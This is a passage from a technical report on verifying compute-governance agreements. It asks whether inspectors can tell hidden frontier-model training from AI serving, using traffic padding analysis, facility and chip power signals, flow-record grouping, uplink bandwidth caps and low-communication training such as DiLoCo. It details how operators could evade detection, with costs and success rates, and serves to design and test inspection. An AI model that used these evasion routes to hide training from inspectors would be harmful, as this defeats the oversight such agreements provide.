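The protection also weakens as the stream gets longer, because every interval uses some of the budget. Sabzi and colleagues describe the loss as growing roughly with the square root of the stream's length. With one-second intervals at ε = 1 each, the standard rules for adding up budgets give a total of about 12 after 100 seconds. A traffic pattern could then be up to 160,000 times as likely under one stream as under the other. After a day the total exceeds 2,000, which is too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

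These totals are worst-case limits, and an inspector may not be able to extract that much. Sabzi and colleagues report that small amounts of noise defeated the best available classifiers for identifying videos from encrypted traffic. But a better classifier may later succeed where current ones fail. On unprotected streams of 100 videos, an established classifier was right only 1% of the time, while a new one that the team built was right more than 99% of the time.

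*NetShaper* is also a poor match for training in other ways. It is meant to hide content, such as which video someone is watching. Sabzi and colleagues list hiding the type of traffic as a non-goal, although they say the method could be adapted to it. The sender also drops payload that has waited longer than the chosen window, so the chips would have to resend any lost gradients.

Researchers have measured the overheads of such defences most often in web browsing. In *Toward an Efficient Website Fingerprinting Defense*, Juarez, Imani and colleagues (2015) filled unusual gaps in users' traffic with dummy messages. This cut an attacker's accuracy at identifying websites from 91% to 20%, with less than 60% extra bandwidth and no added delay. Earlier defences had made pages take two to four times as long to load and used 40% to 350% extra bandwidth. In *DeTorrent*, Holland, Oh and colleagues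 (2023) report that a later attack based on neural networks defeated the 2015 method. Their own random padding cut accuracy from 93.4% to 31.9% with 98.9% extra bandwidth. For encrypted website lookups, Bushart and Rossow (2019) found in *Padding Ain't Enough* that hiding message sizes left enough timing information to identify at least half of the test visits for 80% of the sites. All these attackers had to identify one website among many from a short visit, whereas an inspector has to answer a yes-or-no question and can record for months.

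### The same cadence in a power meter

None of these teams tested its padding on the fabric of a training cluster. The nearest evidence comes from measurements of how training affects the chips themselves, and network padding leaves those effects largely unchanged. Chips draw less power when they stop computing to wait for gradients, whatever the fabric is carrying. Shaping can make this drop easier to see by lengthening the wait, which doubles at half speed in the example. Overlapping communication with computing shortens the wait and would probably weaken the power signal too.

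Kimpson and colleagues simulated the power draw of a whole facility in which one large job, either training or serving, used 90% of the peak power for AI work while smaller training jobs ran in the background. They used five-minute recordings and allowed a false alarm on 1% of recordings without the large training run.

Detection depended heavily on a steady cadence. A conventional test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs when the average cadence stayed the same, 59% when it wandered by 0.1 hertz (cycles per second), and 23% when it wandered by 0.4 hertz.

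Their own detector tracks the cadence as it changes. It cuts the recording into 36 overlapping pieces of 16 seconds and computes a spectrum for each. It finds the path through these spectra that stays on the strongest frequencies without jumping far from one piece to the next. This method detected at least 96% of training runs, even when the cadence wandered by as much as 1.5 hertz.

The meter can be fairly simple, but it has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%, and with one-second averages it fell to 32%.

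The detector searched only for cadences between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, or steps of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. The example's ten-second steps would fall outside that range. An inspector can search for slower cadences too, but each piece of the recording must then be longer, so the detector responds more slowly to drift.

### Detecting operators who try to hide

The team also simulated operators who knew the detector and changed their training schedule to evade it. The detector still caught at least 95% of the recordings in 43 of the 46 settings tested, which covered eight strategies. The strongest strategy they found, tested separately, hid 73% of five-minute recordings.

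Longer observation detected most of these runs. The team combined evidence from successive recordings into one test with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% for a whole run. Against the strongest strategy, the test flagged 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. Against another strategy, which hid 55% of recordings, it flagged every run within six hours.

Longer observation wouldn't have exposed most of the 13% of runs that went undetected for the full day. In 25 of the 200 simulated runs, the evidence didn't accumulate on average, so this test would never flag them. Repeated observation helps only if each recording contains at least a little information about the training.

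Neither strategy slowed the chips, but with both, the model learned less from the same amount of compute. To reach the same result as ordinary training, the strongest strategy needed 93% more compute and the other needed 267% more, which would lengthen a 90-day run on the same hardware to about 174 and 330 days, respectively. After the team tuned the training settings separately for the strongest strategy, that strategy still needed 81% more compute.

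The cost figures come from a 30-million-parameter language model on a single chip, more than 20,000 times smaller than the model in the example. They may not hold for frontier models. The detection figures come from a power simulation in which only the training part follows published measurements, so they are weaker evidence than measurements would be. The detector also responds to any training-like rhythm, including that of some legitimate batch processing. An operator with enough energy storage could flatten the power draw before it reaches the meter, although a second meter behind the storage would show the rhythm.

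### Evidence from individual chips

Three studies measured real chips. In one of them, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including power, temperature and memory use. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine chip models and trained a classifier to tell training from other work. It was right 98.2% of the time and misclassified 3.06% of non-training runs as training.

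They then spent five rounds improving the classifier and designing disguises against it. Its average accuracy on disguises it hadn't seen before was 95.2%, or 92.2% including disguises designed with knowledge of the classifier. On the hardest workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. The classifier detected at least 99.6% of training that ran on several chips at once, which is closer to what happens in a large cluster, although the largest of these tests used only eight chips.

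The figures hold only if the counters are genuine. Rahman and Tajdari assume that the hardware prevents the operator from changing them or feeding in false values.

An external probe avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and took 10 million readings a second. From five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, their classifier separated training, serving and non-AI computing with 97% accuracy. One of the clearest signs was the chip's parameter update, which doesn't involve the fabric and so would appear even if a run never sent gradients between racks.

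The four disguises tested reduced training throughput by 28% to 69%. To test each disguise, the classifier was trained on the other three. It detected three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule that looked for the parameter update raised detection of the fourth to at least 98%.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe on the same chip model but fitted the detector only to recordings of the declared work (answering users, reading prompts and idling). The detector flagged anything different. It flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Running continuously, it caught all 188 hidden training episodes, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

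The weak point is the recording of the declared work. If it leaves out a workload, the detector raises alarms constantly, so the inspector notices. If the operator trains during the recording, the detector can treat training as normal without any sign of a problem. In one test, one kind of disguised run went completely undetected when training made up about 5% of the part of the recording that sets the alarm threshold.

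| Study | Where the readings come from | Undisguised training | Hardest disguise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power meter | At least 96% of five-minute recordings | 87% of runs after a day | No real power data |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98.2% accuracy overall | 43% | Operator must not control the counters |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on one chip | 97% accuracy overall | 48–88%, or at least 98% with the added rule | One chip |
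| Kimpson | Current probe on one chip | At least 99.9% of windows | At least 99.9% of windows | One chip, a small model and a reference recording that the operator may corrupt |

False alarms that are rare on one chip add up in a cluster. At the 3.06% rate of Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, about 140 of the example's 4,608 chips would look like training even if all of them served users. One alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 500 alarms an hour across the cluster. An inspector would have to combine readings from many chips. Thousands of chips in one training run should be flagged at the same time and stay flagged for weeks, whereas independent false alarms would be scattered. But chips running the same serving software may also produce false alarms at the same time, and an inspector would need recordings from a real serving cluster to find out how often.

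## Whether a padded fabric would pass for a serving cluster

Padding can hide when gradients cross the fabric, but it leaves a large, steady stream of traffic that the operator has to explain. Whether a real serving workload could produce a similar stream depends on which machines exchange the data. Copies of a model that answer different users exchange almost nothing, while the chips that jointly run one copy can exchange more data than a training run sends between racks.

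### Traffic between copies

In July 2026, Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured training and serving on the same small cluster, two servers with two Nvidia A100 chips each, connected by a single 100-gigabit link. Two training jobs, one with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and one with a small mixture-of-experts model, sent an average of 1 to 3 gigabytes a second over the link. When a server answered text prompts with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the link carried about 10 kilobytes a second, roughly 100,000 times less than the low end of the training range, with short spikes as requests arrived.

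Generated images need more bandwidth than text. With one request every two seconds for a 1,024-by-1,024-pixel image, traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes a second, or roughly 1.4 megabytes per image. Short video clips caused less traffic than images because the chips computed for much longer between transfers. Image traffic grows with the number of images, so a rack making ten a second would send about 14 megabytes a second.

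The gap between training and serving is so wide that measurement errors hardly matter, but the test covers only one kind of serving. The text model ran on a single server, so the traffic among its chips never reached the link. Large services spread each copy of a model over many servers and move stored data between them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say they tested neither, and they call it a big unknown whether some production workload breaks the pattern.

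### Traffic inside a serving group

A serving cluster first processes the whole prompt at once, then generates the answer one token at a time. For every token they process, the chips store intermediate numbers that they need again for each later token. These numbers, called the KV cache, are the model's stored context.

Stored context is far larger than the text it comes from. Calabria (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics*, a draft of common definitions for network tests, gives its size in bytes as

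2 × layers × attention heads × numbers per head × tokens × bytes per number

counting only the heads that store their own values. For a typical model of about 70 billion parameters, with 80 layers, 8 such heads, 128 numbers per head and two bytes per number, each token takes 328 kilobytes. A prompt of 32,768 tokens is about 130 kilobytes of text and becomes 10.7 gigabytes of stored context.

A request's stored context doesn't cross the fabric if the same chips process the prompt and generate the answer. Many operators now use separate chips for the two phases, because processing prompts needs fast arithmetic and generating text needs fast memory. Every request's context then has to travel from one group of chips to the other. *ARK* (2026), a paper on routing these transfers, calls the split common practice and cites Moonshot AI's Kimi chatbot and a published set-up for DeepSeek-V3 on 96 Nvidia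 H100 chips. According to *Lynx* (2026), a 23.5-gigabyte context takes roughly two seconds to cross a 100-gigabit link.

These transfers can keep links busy for long periods. *An Optical KV Cache Network for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) analyzes one application in a production trace from Alibaba. Over a week, the hourly average time to move the stored context was typically 1.10 times the time to process the prompt. AI agents add to the load, since when an agent appends a short result to a long conversation, the system may move the whole context while the chips process only the new tokens.

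*Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), by researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, has the most useful measurements. They ran six models on a server with eight Nvidia H200 chips and calculated how fast each produced stored context. The rates were about 1 to 60 gigabits a second. MiniMax-M2.5, which uses conventional attention in every layer, reached 60 with prompts of 32,000 tokens. Ring-2.5-1T, a much larger model in which most layers keep only a small, fixed amount of state, reached 2.6.

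Nine such servers hold 72 chips, as many as a rack in the example cluster. A rack that only processed prompts for MiniMax-M2.5 would send about 67 gigabytes a second, a quarter of the 264 that a rack in the example averages while training. With Ring-2.5-1T it would send about 2.9 gigabytes a second. Newer chips process prompts faster and so send more. If a rack processed the MiniMax prompts four times as fast, its traffic would match the training run's average.

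Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Methodology for AI Inference Serving Network Fabrics*, write that serving now uses data-centre networks on a scale comparable to training, with sustained transfers of several terabytes a second across a cluster. The document is an unfinished draft that defines laboratory tests and reports no measurements. The Moonshot figures make the claim plausible for conventional models, since 512 chips would send nearly half a terabyte a second. For Ring-2.5-1T, 10,000 chips would send only about 0.2 terabytes a second.

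Mixture-of-experts models can put even more traffic on the fabric while they generate text, because their chips exchange tokens in every expert layer. Calabria and colleagues calculate the traffic for a group of 96 chips in 12 servers, with 128 tokens per chip at a time and eight experts per token. Each chip sends 153 kilobytes to every other chip in the group, and 88 of its 95 partners are in other servers, so it sends about 13.5 megabytes per layer through its fabric link. With 60 expert layers, results of equal size coming back, and a token every 50 milliseconds for each user, the link would carry about 32 gigabytes a second. That is nearly two-thirds of the capacity of a 400-gigabit link, and about nine times the average for a chip in the training example.

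This is the strongest example of honest serving producing heavy traffic, but it depends on the hardware. The traffic crosses the fabric because the group consists of eight-chip servers. In a rack that joins 72 chips with a scale-up network, a group that fits in the rack sends no expert traffic over the fabric. On either hardware, an inspector who measures at the edge of the whole group would see none of this traffic.

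Loading a model causes a large traffic spike in any serving cluster. At one byte per parameter, a copy of DeepSeek-R1 is 671 gigabytes, and a rack has to fetch all of it before it can serve requests. The transfer goes in one direction and happens rarely, so an inspector should be able to tell it from gradient traffic, which every rack sends and receives in equal amounts.

### Comparing the two fabrics

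The table sets honest serving against the example's training run behind constant-rate shaping.

| Feature | Serving cluster | Padded training cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Average level per rack | About 1 MB/s for text; 3 to 67 GB/s or more where racks send stored context | At least 264 GB/s each way, plus padding |
| Variation by hour | Follows users' requests | None, unless the operator varies the rate |
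| Equality across ports | Uneven, with high peaks | Nearly equal |
| Congestion signals | Irregular, where several transfers meet | Rare or constant with end-to-end padding; in step with training with link padding |
| Who exchanges data | Partners change with the load; stored context mostly goes one way | Fixed partners; equal traffic both ways |

The average traffic level would expose most padded clusters, because padding can only raise it. At a constant half speed, a rack in the example sends 1.8 terabytes a second, about 27 times what the prompt-processing rack with H200 chips would send. But a cluster of newer chips that serves a conventional model and moves stored context between racks could reach the level of a training run whose padding ratio is close to 1. An inspector who has only the average would then need to know which model the cluster claims to serve.

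The balance between sending and receiving is harder to imitate than the volume of traffic. A rack that processes prompts mainly sends stored context, and a rack that generates answers mainly receives it. In an all-reduce, every rack must send and receive about twice the gradient's size in every step. The operator could add dummy data in the quiet direction but can't remove payload from the busy one. Serving traffic is less one-sided in clusters that keep stored context in a shared pool, as *ARK* and *Lynx* both describe, because racks that process prompts fetch old context as well as send new context.

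Hourly variation in fabric traffic is weak evidence that a cluster is serving users. Serving traffic follows demand, and the Moonshot researchers describe request volumes and lengths that fluctuate continuously. Fressancourt and colleagues point out that serving people on the Internet inherently involves Internet traffic, while training in one data centre need not, so an inspector could check whether traffic on the fabric rises and falls with traffic at the building's edge. But an operator could change the padded rate on a daily schedule without slowing training much. In the example, running the fabric at half speed by day and a quarter speed at night would lengthen steps by 7% and 22% respectively, if the chips can't compute while they send.

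Equal traffic on all ports is also weak evidence. Jain's fairness index measures equality as the square of the sum of the rates, divided by the number of ports times the sum of the squared rates. The index is 1 if every port carries the same rate, and 0.9 if half the ports carry twice as much as the other half. A padded fabric would score almost exactly 1 over any period. A serving cluster would probably score lower over a few seconds, since Calabria describes low average use with high peaks as characteristic of serving. But operators balance the load across their machines, so the difference would shrink over longer periods.

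Congestion signals could help an inspector who can read switch counters tell a padded fabric from a serving cluster. When several chips finish processing prompts at the same moment and send the results to one generating chip, their packets queue at that chip's port, and the switch marks packets or sends pause signals. Calabria and colleagues propose a test in which up to 32 machines each send 16 megabytes to one port. A 400-gigabit port needs about 10 milliseconds to receive the data from all 32. In a real service, such queues would form at irregular times and places. A fabric with end-to-end padding at half speed would have few queues, and one at full speed might have them constantly. With link padding, the switches still forward gradients in bursts, so their congestion signals would repeat with each training step. These predictions are based on how the equipment works, and none of the studies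 recorded congestion signals on a padded training cluster.

The fabric's design is another clue. For training, Calabria's draft calls for enough capacity for every chip to send at full speed between racks, but it accepts a half or a quarter of that for serving. An operator who declares a cluster for serving and builds a full-speed fabric has paid for capacity that serving rarely needs. A full-speed fabric is weak evidence by itself, because many operators will have converted older training clusters to serving. The example's training run could also still work on a fabric with a quarter of the capacity, with steps 22% longer.

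### Grouping machines by who exchanges data

An inspector can also ignore size and timing and look only at which machines exchange data. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this in a Huawei data centre, where customers rent chips without disclosing what they run. To find slow links and switches, the system has to work out each customer's training set-up from the outside.

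The system reads flow records, which list each transfer's start time, duration and size, and the machines and switches it involved. It first groups any two chips that exchanged data and keeps merging groups until none are connected. Traffic inside a server never reaches the switches, so the system also merges groups that occupy exactly the same servers. From one minute of records on 2,880 chips, it found 19 training jobs, and the customers confirmed the result.

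Next, the system classifies the traffic between each pair of chips. Long gaps between transfers mark the boundaries between training steps. If all of a pair's transfers within a step have the same size, the system labels them pipeline traffic. If the sizes vary, it labels them gradients, which the software sends in several chunks. Some gradient pairs look like pipeline pairs, so the system also applies the rule that if chips A and B exchange gradients, and B and C do too, then A and C belong to the same gradient group. On five jobs with 1,024 chips each, one minute of records gave 96% accuracy without this rule and 100% with it. In another test, Jiang and colleagues rebuilt the timeline of a job's steps to within 0.3%.

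These results come from an ideal case for the inspector, because nobody was trying to hide anything. Every job was also a training job, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the method tells training from serving. Constant-rate padding between servers would remove the differences in size and timing that the second stage relies on. But the first stage uses only whether two machines exchange traffic, so padding the connections that a job already uses would leave the groups unchanged.

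To hide the groups, an operator would have to send the same amount of traffic between every pair of machines. If a chip has payload for only one partner but must send at the same rate to 63 partners, the payload gets a sixty-third of the link and takes 63 times as long. The table applies this to the example, assuming that all links run at full speed, chips wait during the exchange, and gradients go directly to the chips that need them.

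| Pairs with equal traffic | How gradients travel | Exchange | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All racks | Each rack sends to the next in a ring | 46 s | 5.5 times as long |
| All racks | Each rack sends equal shares to all others | 0.73 s | No change |
| All chips in different racks | Equal shares to the 63 chips with the same slice | 53 s | 6.2 times as long |
| All chips in different racks | To one chip in a ring | 55 min | Over 300 times as long |

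Disguising the traffic between racks can add no overhead, because some all-reduce methods already spread that traffic evenly. Disguising the traffic between individual chips adds a lot under any of these methods, since each chip in the example would have to send to 4,536 chips in other racks, only 63 of which need its data. An inspector therefore learns much more from records that identify individual chips than from records that identify only racks. Encrypted tunnels between racks would remove chip addresses from a tap's recordings, but not from counters inside the racks.

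Equal traffic between all pairs would hide where one job ends and another begins, but it wouldn't look much like serving. The first stage of Jiang and colleagues' method would report one job with 4,608 chips. A serving cluster can also appear as one large group, because many systems send each request's stored context to whichever generating chips have the least work, so over a minute most prompt-processing machines would send something to most generating machines. But chips that process prompts for different users would have little reason to exchange data, so a map of the serving cluster's traffic would have large gaps. Sharing stored context between machines would fill some of those gaps.

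### Honest clusters with flat or heavy traffic

Several legitimate practices resemble one part of the pattern:

- Batch serving works through a queue of documents day and night, so its traffic has no daily cycle. It remains small between copies, because a rack can only read and write so much text.
- Some serving software pads expert traffic to a fixed size while it generates text, because chips can then run a program prepared in advance. Calabria describes this as a standard mode that wastes a little bandwidth to save time. It is heavy, regular and full of dummy data, but it stays within one serving group.
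- An operator may pad links to protect customers' privacy. The case is stronger for lines between buildings than for cables between racks that the operator guards.
- In reinforcement learning, the chips that generate text need fresh parameters after each update. For a 671-billion-parameter model that could mean hundreds of gigabytes per copy, repeated for as long as the run lasts. Whether this is a false alarm depends on whether the agreement allows it.
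- Researchers use many chips for experiments, and some clusters run weather simulations or other scientific work. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested neither, and both can produce heavy, rhythmic traffic between servers.

No single item on this list would easily explain flat, heavy, two-way traffic between all of a cluster's racks for weeks. Combinations are harder to rule out. A cluster that serves a conventional model from separate prompt and generating racks, runs batch jobs at night and pads its links for privacy would match several rows of the comparison. None of these studies measured how often an inspector would wrongly flag such a cluster, so any false-alarm rate for the network signal would be a guess.

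Inspectors could also flatten traffic themselves. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* describes a gateway that holds packets back, in windows of perhaps 10 milliseconds, and releases them on a fixed schedule to stop an operator from smuggling out information in their timing. The paper also proposes giving each connection a fixed number of packets per window and having the gateway decide the order of connections. The remaining variation would then come almost entirely from connections opening and closing.

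Because the gateway evens out the packets, an inspector who wants to compare fabric traffic with user demand would have to count connections or measure traffic before it reaches the gateway. The gateway does not change traffic inside the fabric, but if inspectors installed similar devices between racks, they would erase the rhythm of training traffic that another inspector might be looking for.

### Making the operator account for padding

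An inspector can treat unexplained padding as a discrepancy without first proving that it hides training. The operator would declare where it sends dummy traffic, why, and at what rate, and the inspector would check whether the rest of the traffic fits the declared work.

An inspector can use the formula for stored context to make that check for the heaviest kind of legitimate traffic. If the operator declares the model and the number of prompt tokens processed each day, the inspector can calculate how many bytes should have moved. With the 70-billion-parameter model described above, a rack that averages 264 gigabytes a second would have to process about 800,000 prompt tokens a second, or 70 billion a day, and the operator would need enough customers to account for them. A system may also move a long context again without reprocessing its tokens, so the declaration would have to cover transfers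 from storage too.

The inspector could also require dummy bytes with known content. The fingerprinting gateway does this on a small scale when it sets the unused padding bits in network packets to zero. On a fabric, the operator could generate dummy data from a number the inspector also knows. The inspector could then sample packets and recompute their expected contents, and any mismatch would need an explanation. This check would have to happen before encryption or use keys disclosed later, so it gives up the main advantage of counting bytes, which is that the inspector never looks at content.

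A simpler test would be to ask the operator, at short notice, to switch off the padding for an hour. A genuine serving cluster would then show its ordinary traffic. A training cluster would have to show its synchronization bursts or stop training, and if it stopped, its traffic would fall far below what the declared services require. The operator could not easily produce convincing serving traffic within minutes, because real serving software depends on loaded models and incoming requests. The test does require that the inspector can confirm the padding is off.

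All these checks rely on the operator's declarations and some access to its equipment. They also fail if the agreement lets the operator add any amount of padding for privacy without justifying it.

### Capping the uplink

If the traffic entering and leaving each rack is capped, it doesn't matter whether that traffic is constant, random or bursty, only whether the cap allows enough of it for training. The device on the uplink counts all bytes, so dummy data uses up the same allowance as gradients.

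Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume that a chip serving DeepSeek-R1 produces at most about 10,000 tokens a second and that each token takes two bytes after compression. A 72-chip group then needs 1.44 megabytes a second, which they round to one. In their experiments, all the serving tests stayed below a megabyte a second apart from model loading, while the training jobs that synchronised at every step averaged at least a gigabyte a second. Based on the estimate and the experiments, they suggest a threshold of 1 to 10 megabits a second (0.125 to 1.25 megabytes) for distinguishing serving from training, a hard cap of 1 megabyte a second, and an alert when more than 2 gigabytes cross the link in an hour.

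The inspector would propose the limit, and the operator could negotiate a higher one by showing that its service needs more. The operator would also have to vouch that the monitoring covers every link and that nobody has altered the readings. The prototype's software counters are easy to fake, so this guarantee is weak. Short bursts of training between the 15-second readings could also avoid the alert until they showed up in the hourly total. A hard cap doesn't have this weakness. Sarbakysh and Moskvin also report that the company Amodo has used network cards with their own processors to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays.

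The cap of 1 megabyte a second is tight even for genuine serving. It is below the 1.44 megabytes a second that the same calculation gives for a full rack. A server that produced images continuously at the prototype's peak rate would send 2.5 gigabytes an hour and set off the hourly alert. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that the choice of cap rests partly on reading the prototype's graphs by eye.

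Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* proposes a looser cap of 1 gigabit a second (125 megabytes a second) in each direction per rack, averaged over a minute. It first estimates the most a rack could serve. A rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips at 50% utilisation performs 360 quadrillion operations a second. A model with 6 trillion parameters, of which 400 billion are active for each token, needs about 800 billion operations per prompt token, so the rack can process about 450,000 prompt tokens a second.

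At four bytes per token, that much incoming text is 1.8 megabytes a second. Tripling that to allow for encryption, formatting and repeated requests gives 5 or 6. Images take more bytes per token, so a service that receives many of them might take in 30 to 60 megabytes a second. The rack generates about 100,000 tokens a second, or 1 to 2 megabytes. If it returns document embeddings for search, its output rises to about 10 megabytes a second. The cap is at least twice the highest of these rates.

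The calculation leaves out the formatting that services add when they send answers word by word, which is about 200 bytes per token according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*. At 100,000 tokens a second, the formatting would add 20 megabytes a second, which still fits under the cap. At the 720,000 tokens a second that Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate a rack could reach, it would add 144 megabytes a second and exceed the cap. An operator could avoid this by adding the formatting on a server outside the rack.

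Lucid Computing states that Claude, an AI model, generated the appendix with these calculations, and that nobody has built the design or tried to defeat it. The steps are easy to follow and the main sums are correct, but the size and active share of the model being trained are estimates. For ordinary synchronous training of a model with 60 trillion parameters, the appendix calculates 26,700 seconds of gradient traffic for every 9.3 seconds of computing. That ratio of nearly 2,900 is close to the slowdown of about 2,100 that the same cap causes in the example.

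Besides a cap, Lucid Computing wants a router that sends each request to a random rack, so that a rack can't choose which other racks receive its data. This would remove the need to check which racks exchange data, provided that the operator can't choose which racks sit behind which router. Lucid Computing treats the operator's control over that placement as the most important remaining risk and recommends that an auditor assign the racks at random and reassign them regularly.

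Random routing makes serving less efficient. If a user's next message goes to a different rack, that rack doesn't have the stored context and has to process the whole conversation again. For an agent that adds 1,000 tokens to a 100,000-token conversation, this means about 100 times as much prompt processing. Racks would also have to become sealed appliances that only answer requests, with web searches, code and other tools running elsewhere. Lucid Computing expects this to disrupt debugging and custom research software in particular.

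Loading models is slow under either cap. A 6-trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter would take over 13 hours to load at 1 gigabit a second. At 1 megabyte a second, even DeepSeek-R1 would take nearly eight days. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing occasional large transfers, or loading models through a server that the inspector trusts and that checks the files first.

The most serious objection concerns stored context. A rack that sends 67 gigabytes of stored context a second would need a cap more than 500 times looser than Lucid Computing's. Under Lucid's cap, operators who now process prompts in one rack and generate answers in another would have to do both in the same rack. Moonshot researchers report 54% higher throughput from sending long prompts to a separate cluster with faster chips, but only about 15% at equal cost. Losing that gain would hurt operators, but they could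 bear it. If they negotiate a higher cap instead, training becomes feasible again. The table shows how much the example's synchronous training run would slow down if the cap in each direction were just high enough for a rack of H200 chips to process 32,000-token prompts.

| Cap per rack | What it allows | Length of a training step |
|---|---|---|
| 67 GB/s | Sending stored context of MiniMax-M2.5 | 5 times as long |
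| 38 GB/s | Sending stored context of Qwen3-235B | 8 times |
| 9.3 GB/s | Sending stored context of Qwen3.5-397B | 29 times |
| 2.9 GB/s | Sending stored context of Ring-2.5-1T | 92 times |
| 125 MB/s | Lucid Computing's proposal | About 2,100 times |
| 1 MB/s | Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposal | About 260,000 times |

A bandwidth limit high enough to serve conventional models would slow training but still allow it, whereas newer models with small stored contexts could be served under a limit that slows training almost a hundredfold. An inspector could tighten the limit further by setting it separately for each direction, letting racks that process prompts send a lot but receive little. That would rule out a fast all-reduce, which needs both directions, but it would also prevent those racks from fetching stored context from elsewhere.

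Neither cap restricts what happens inside a rack. An operator could still train a smaller model there, fine-tune an existing one or run reinforcement learning, and Lucid Computing explicitly excludes all three from its claims.

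## Training with fewer synchronizations under a serving-level rate

Both caps rest on the assumption that training synchronizes at every step. An operator who synchronized once every few hundred steps would need a far lower rate. Low-communication training is therefore the most serious challenge to the claim that padding can hide the rhythm of training but not its volume.

### How rare synchronization works

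The best-known method is *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023). Groups of chips start from the same copy of the model, and each trains alone for *H* steps on its own share of the text. Each group then subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The groups average these differences over the network and use the average to update the shared starting copy. Each update also carries over part of the previous updates. Every group starts the next round from the updated copy.

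The difference contains one number per parameter, so it is as large as a gradient. If the groups combine their differences with an all-reduce, as Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) do in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, each group sends the usual payload *V*, but only once every *H* steps. The average rate is

*V*/(*H* × step time)

Douillard and colleagues used *H* = 500 for most of their tests. In the example, each rack would then send 2.64 terabytes every 5,000 seconds, or about 530 megabytes a second. That is 500 times less than in ordinary training, but still about 4 times Lucid Computing's cap of 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second and about 530 times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's cap of 1 megabyte a second.

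The looser cap would no longer prevent the run. Sending the differences takes 5.9 hours for every 1.4 hours of computing, so training takes about 5 times as long as the computing alone if the chips wait for each transfer, and about 4 times as long if they keep computing. A run of 100,000 steps would take 49 to 61 days, compared with 67 years if the racks synchronized at every step. Under the tighter cap, one synchronization takes a month and the run takes almost 17 years.

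Charles and colleagues simulated the training of DeepSeek-V3, which also has 671 billion parameters, with 20-second steps and a synchronization every 300 steps. The link between groups needed 1.7 gigabits a second to keep the chips computing half the time, close to the 1.8 that the rate formula gives for two copies of the model.

### Longer intervals and smaller numbers

An operator can lower the rate further by synchronizing less often or sending each number in fewer bits. The table applies both methods to the example, assuming that the lower-precision numbers still pass through an all-reduce.

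| Steps between synchronizations | Bits per number | Average rate per rack | Compared with 125 MB/s | Compared with 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 16 | 528 MB/s | 4.2 times | 528 times |
| 1,000 | 16 | 264 MB/s | 2.1 times | 264 times |
| 500 | 4 | 132 MB/s | 1.1 times | 132 times |
| 1,000 | 4 | 66 MB/s | Half | 66 times |
| 2,000 | 4 | 33 MB/s | A quarter | 33 times |

The gap to the looser cap closes under assumptions that researchers have tested separately on smaller models, but the gap to the tighter cap stays wide. With 16-bit numbers and no other compression, the racks would have to train for 264,000 steps without synchronizing, and the whole run is only 100,000 steps.

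Longer intervals between synchronizations make the model learn less from the same text. Douillard and colleagues measured this with perplexity, a model's uncertainty about the next token. In a model with 150 million parameters, perplexity was 2.9% higher when synchronizing every 1,000 steps than every 50. Charles and colleagues tested intervals of up to 300 steps. Synchronizing at every step worked worst with this method, but among the other intervals, longer ones gave a higher loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce). This increase shrank as models grew.

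The number of copies also affects the loss. Charles and colleagues trained a model with 2.4 billion parameters and 30 steps between synchronizations. Compared with ordinary training, the loss was 0.1% lower with two copies, 0.3% higher with four and 1.1% higher with eight. For the 64 copies in the example, their fitted formula predicts that the loss would be about 5% higher than with one copy, and that the model would need about 1.6 times as many parameters to make up the difference. This extrapolates to eight times as many copies as they tested. Douillard and colleagues tested 64 copies of a small model and found no loss of quality compared with eight, although the 64-copy run also trained on more text in total.

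Compression had a clearer drawback in the largest test of *DiLoCoX*, which combines the three methods. Qi, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a 107-billion-parameter model on 160 chips, with the links between workers slowed to 1 gigabit a second. The chips synchronized rarely (every 125 steps at first), sent the differences as four-bit numbers, and approximated them with smaller tables that halved their size again. They kept computing while the previous round's differences were in transit.

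| Version | Loss after 4,000 steps | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronizing at every step | 3.90 | 10.4 |
| All three methods | 4.20 | 3,728 |
| Without computing during transfers | 4.15 | 2,197 |
| Without compression | 4.02 | 1,168 |

A loss of 4.20 instead of 3.90 means a perplexity about 35% higher, though Qi and colleagues call the damage to learning negligible. Compression accounts for more than half of the gap, while computing during transfers added only 0.05 to the loss. The test was also too short to show much about how a finished model would compare, since training on a trillion tokens at 3,728 tokens a second would take more than eight years. The same thousandfold reduction would bring the example's traffic down to 264 megabytes a second, still twice the looser cap.

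### How far the method has scaled

Low-communication training has scaled quickly to larger models. Douillard and colleagues trained models of up to 400 million parameters. *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) reached 1.1 billion with four workers that trained independently for about 67 minutes between synchronizations and communicated over links of 127 to 935 megabits a second. The INTELLECT-1 run later reached 10 billion.

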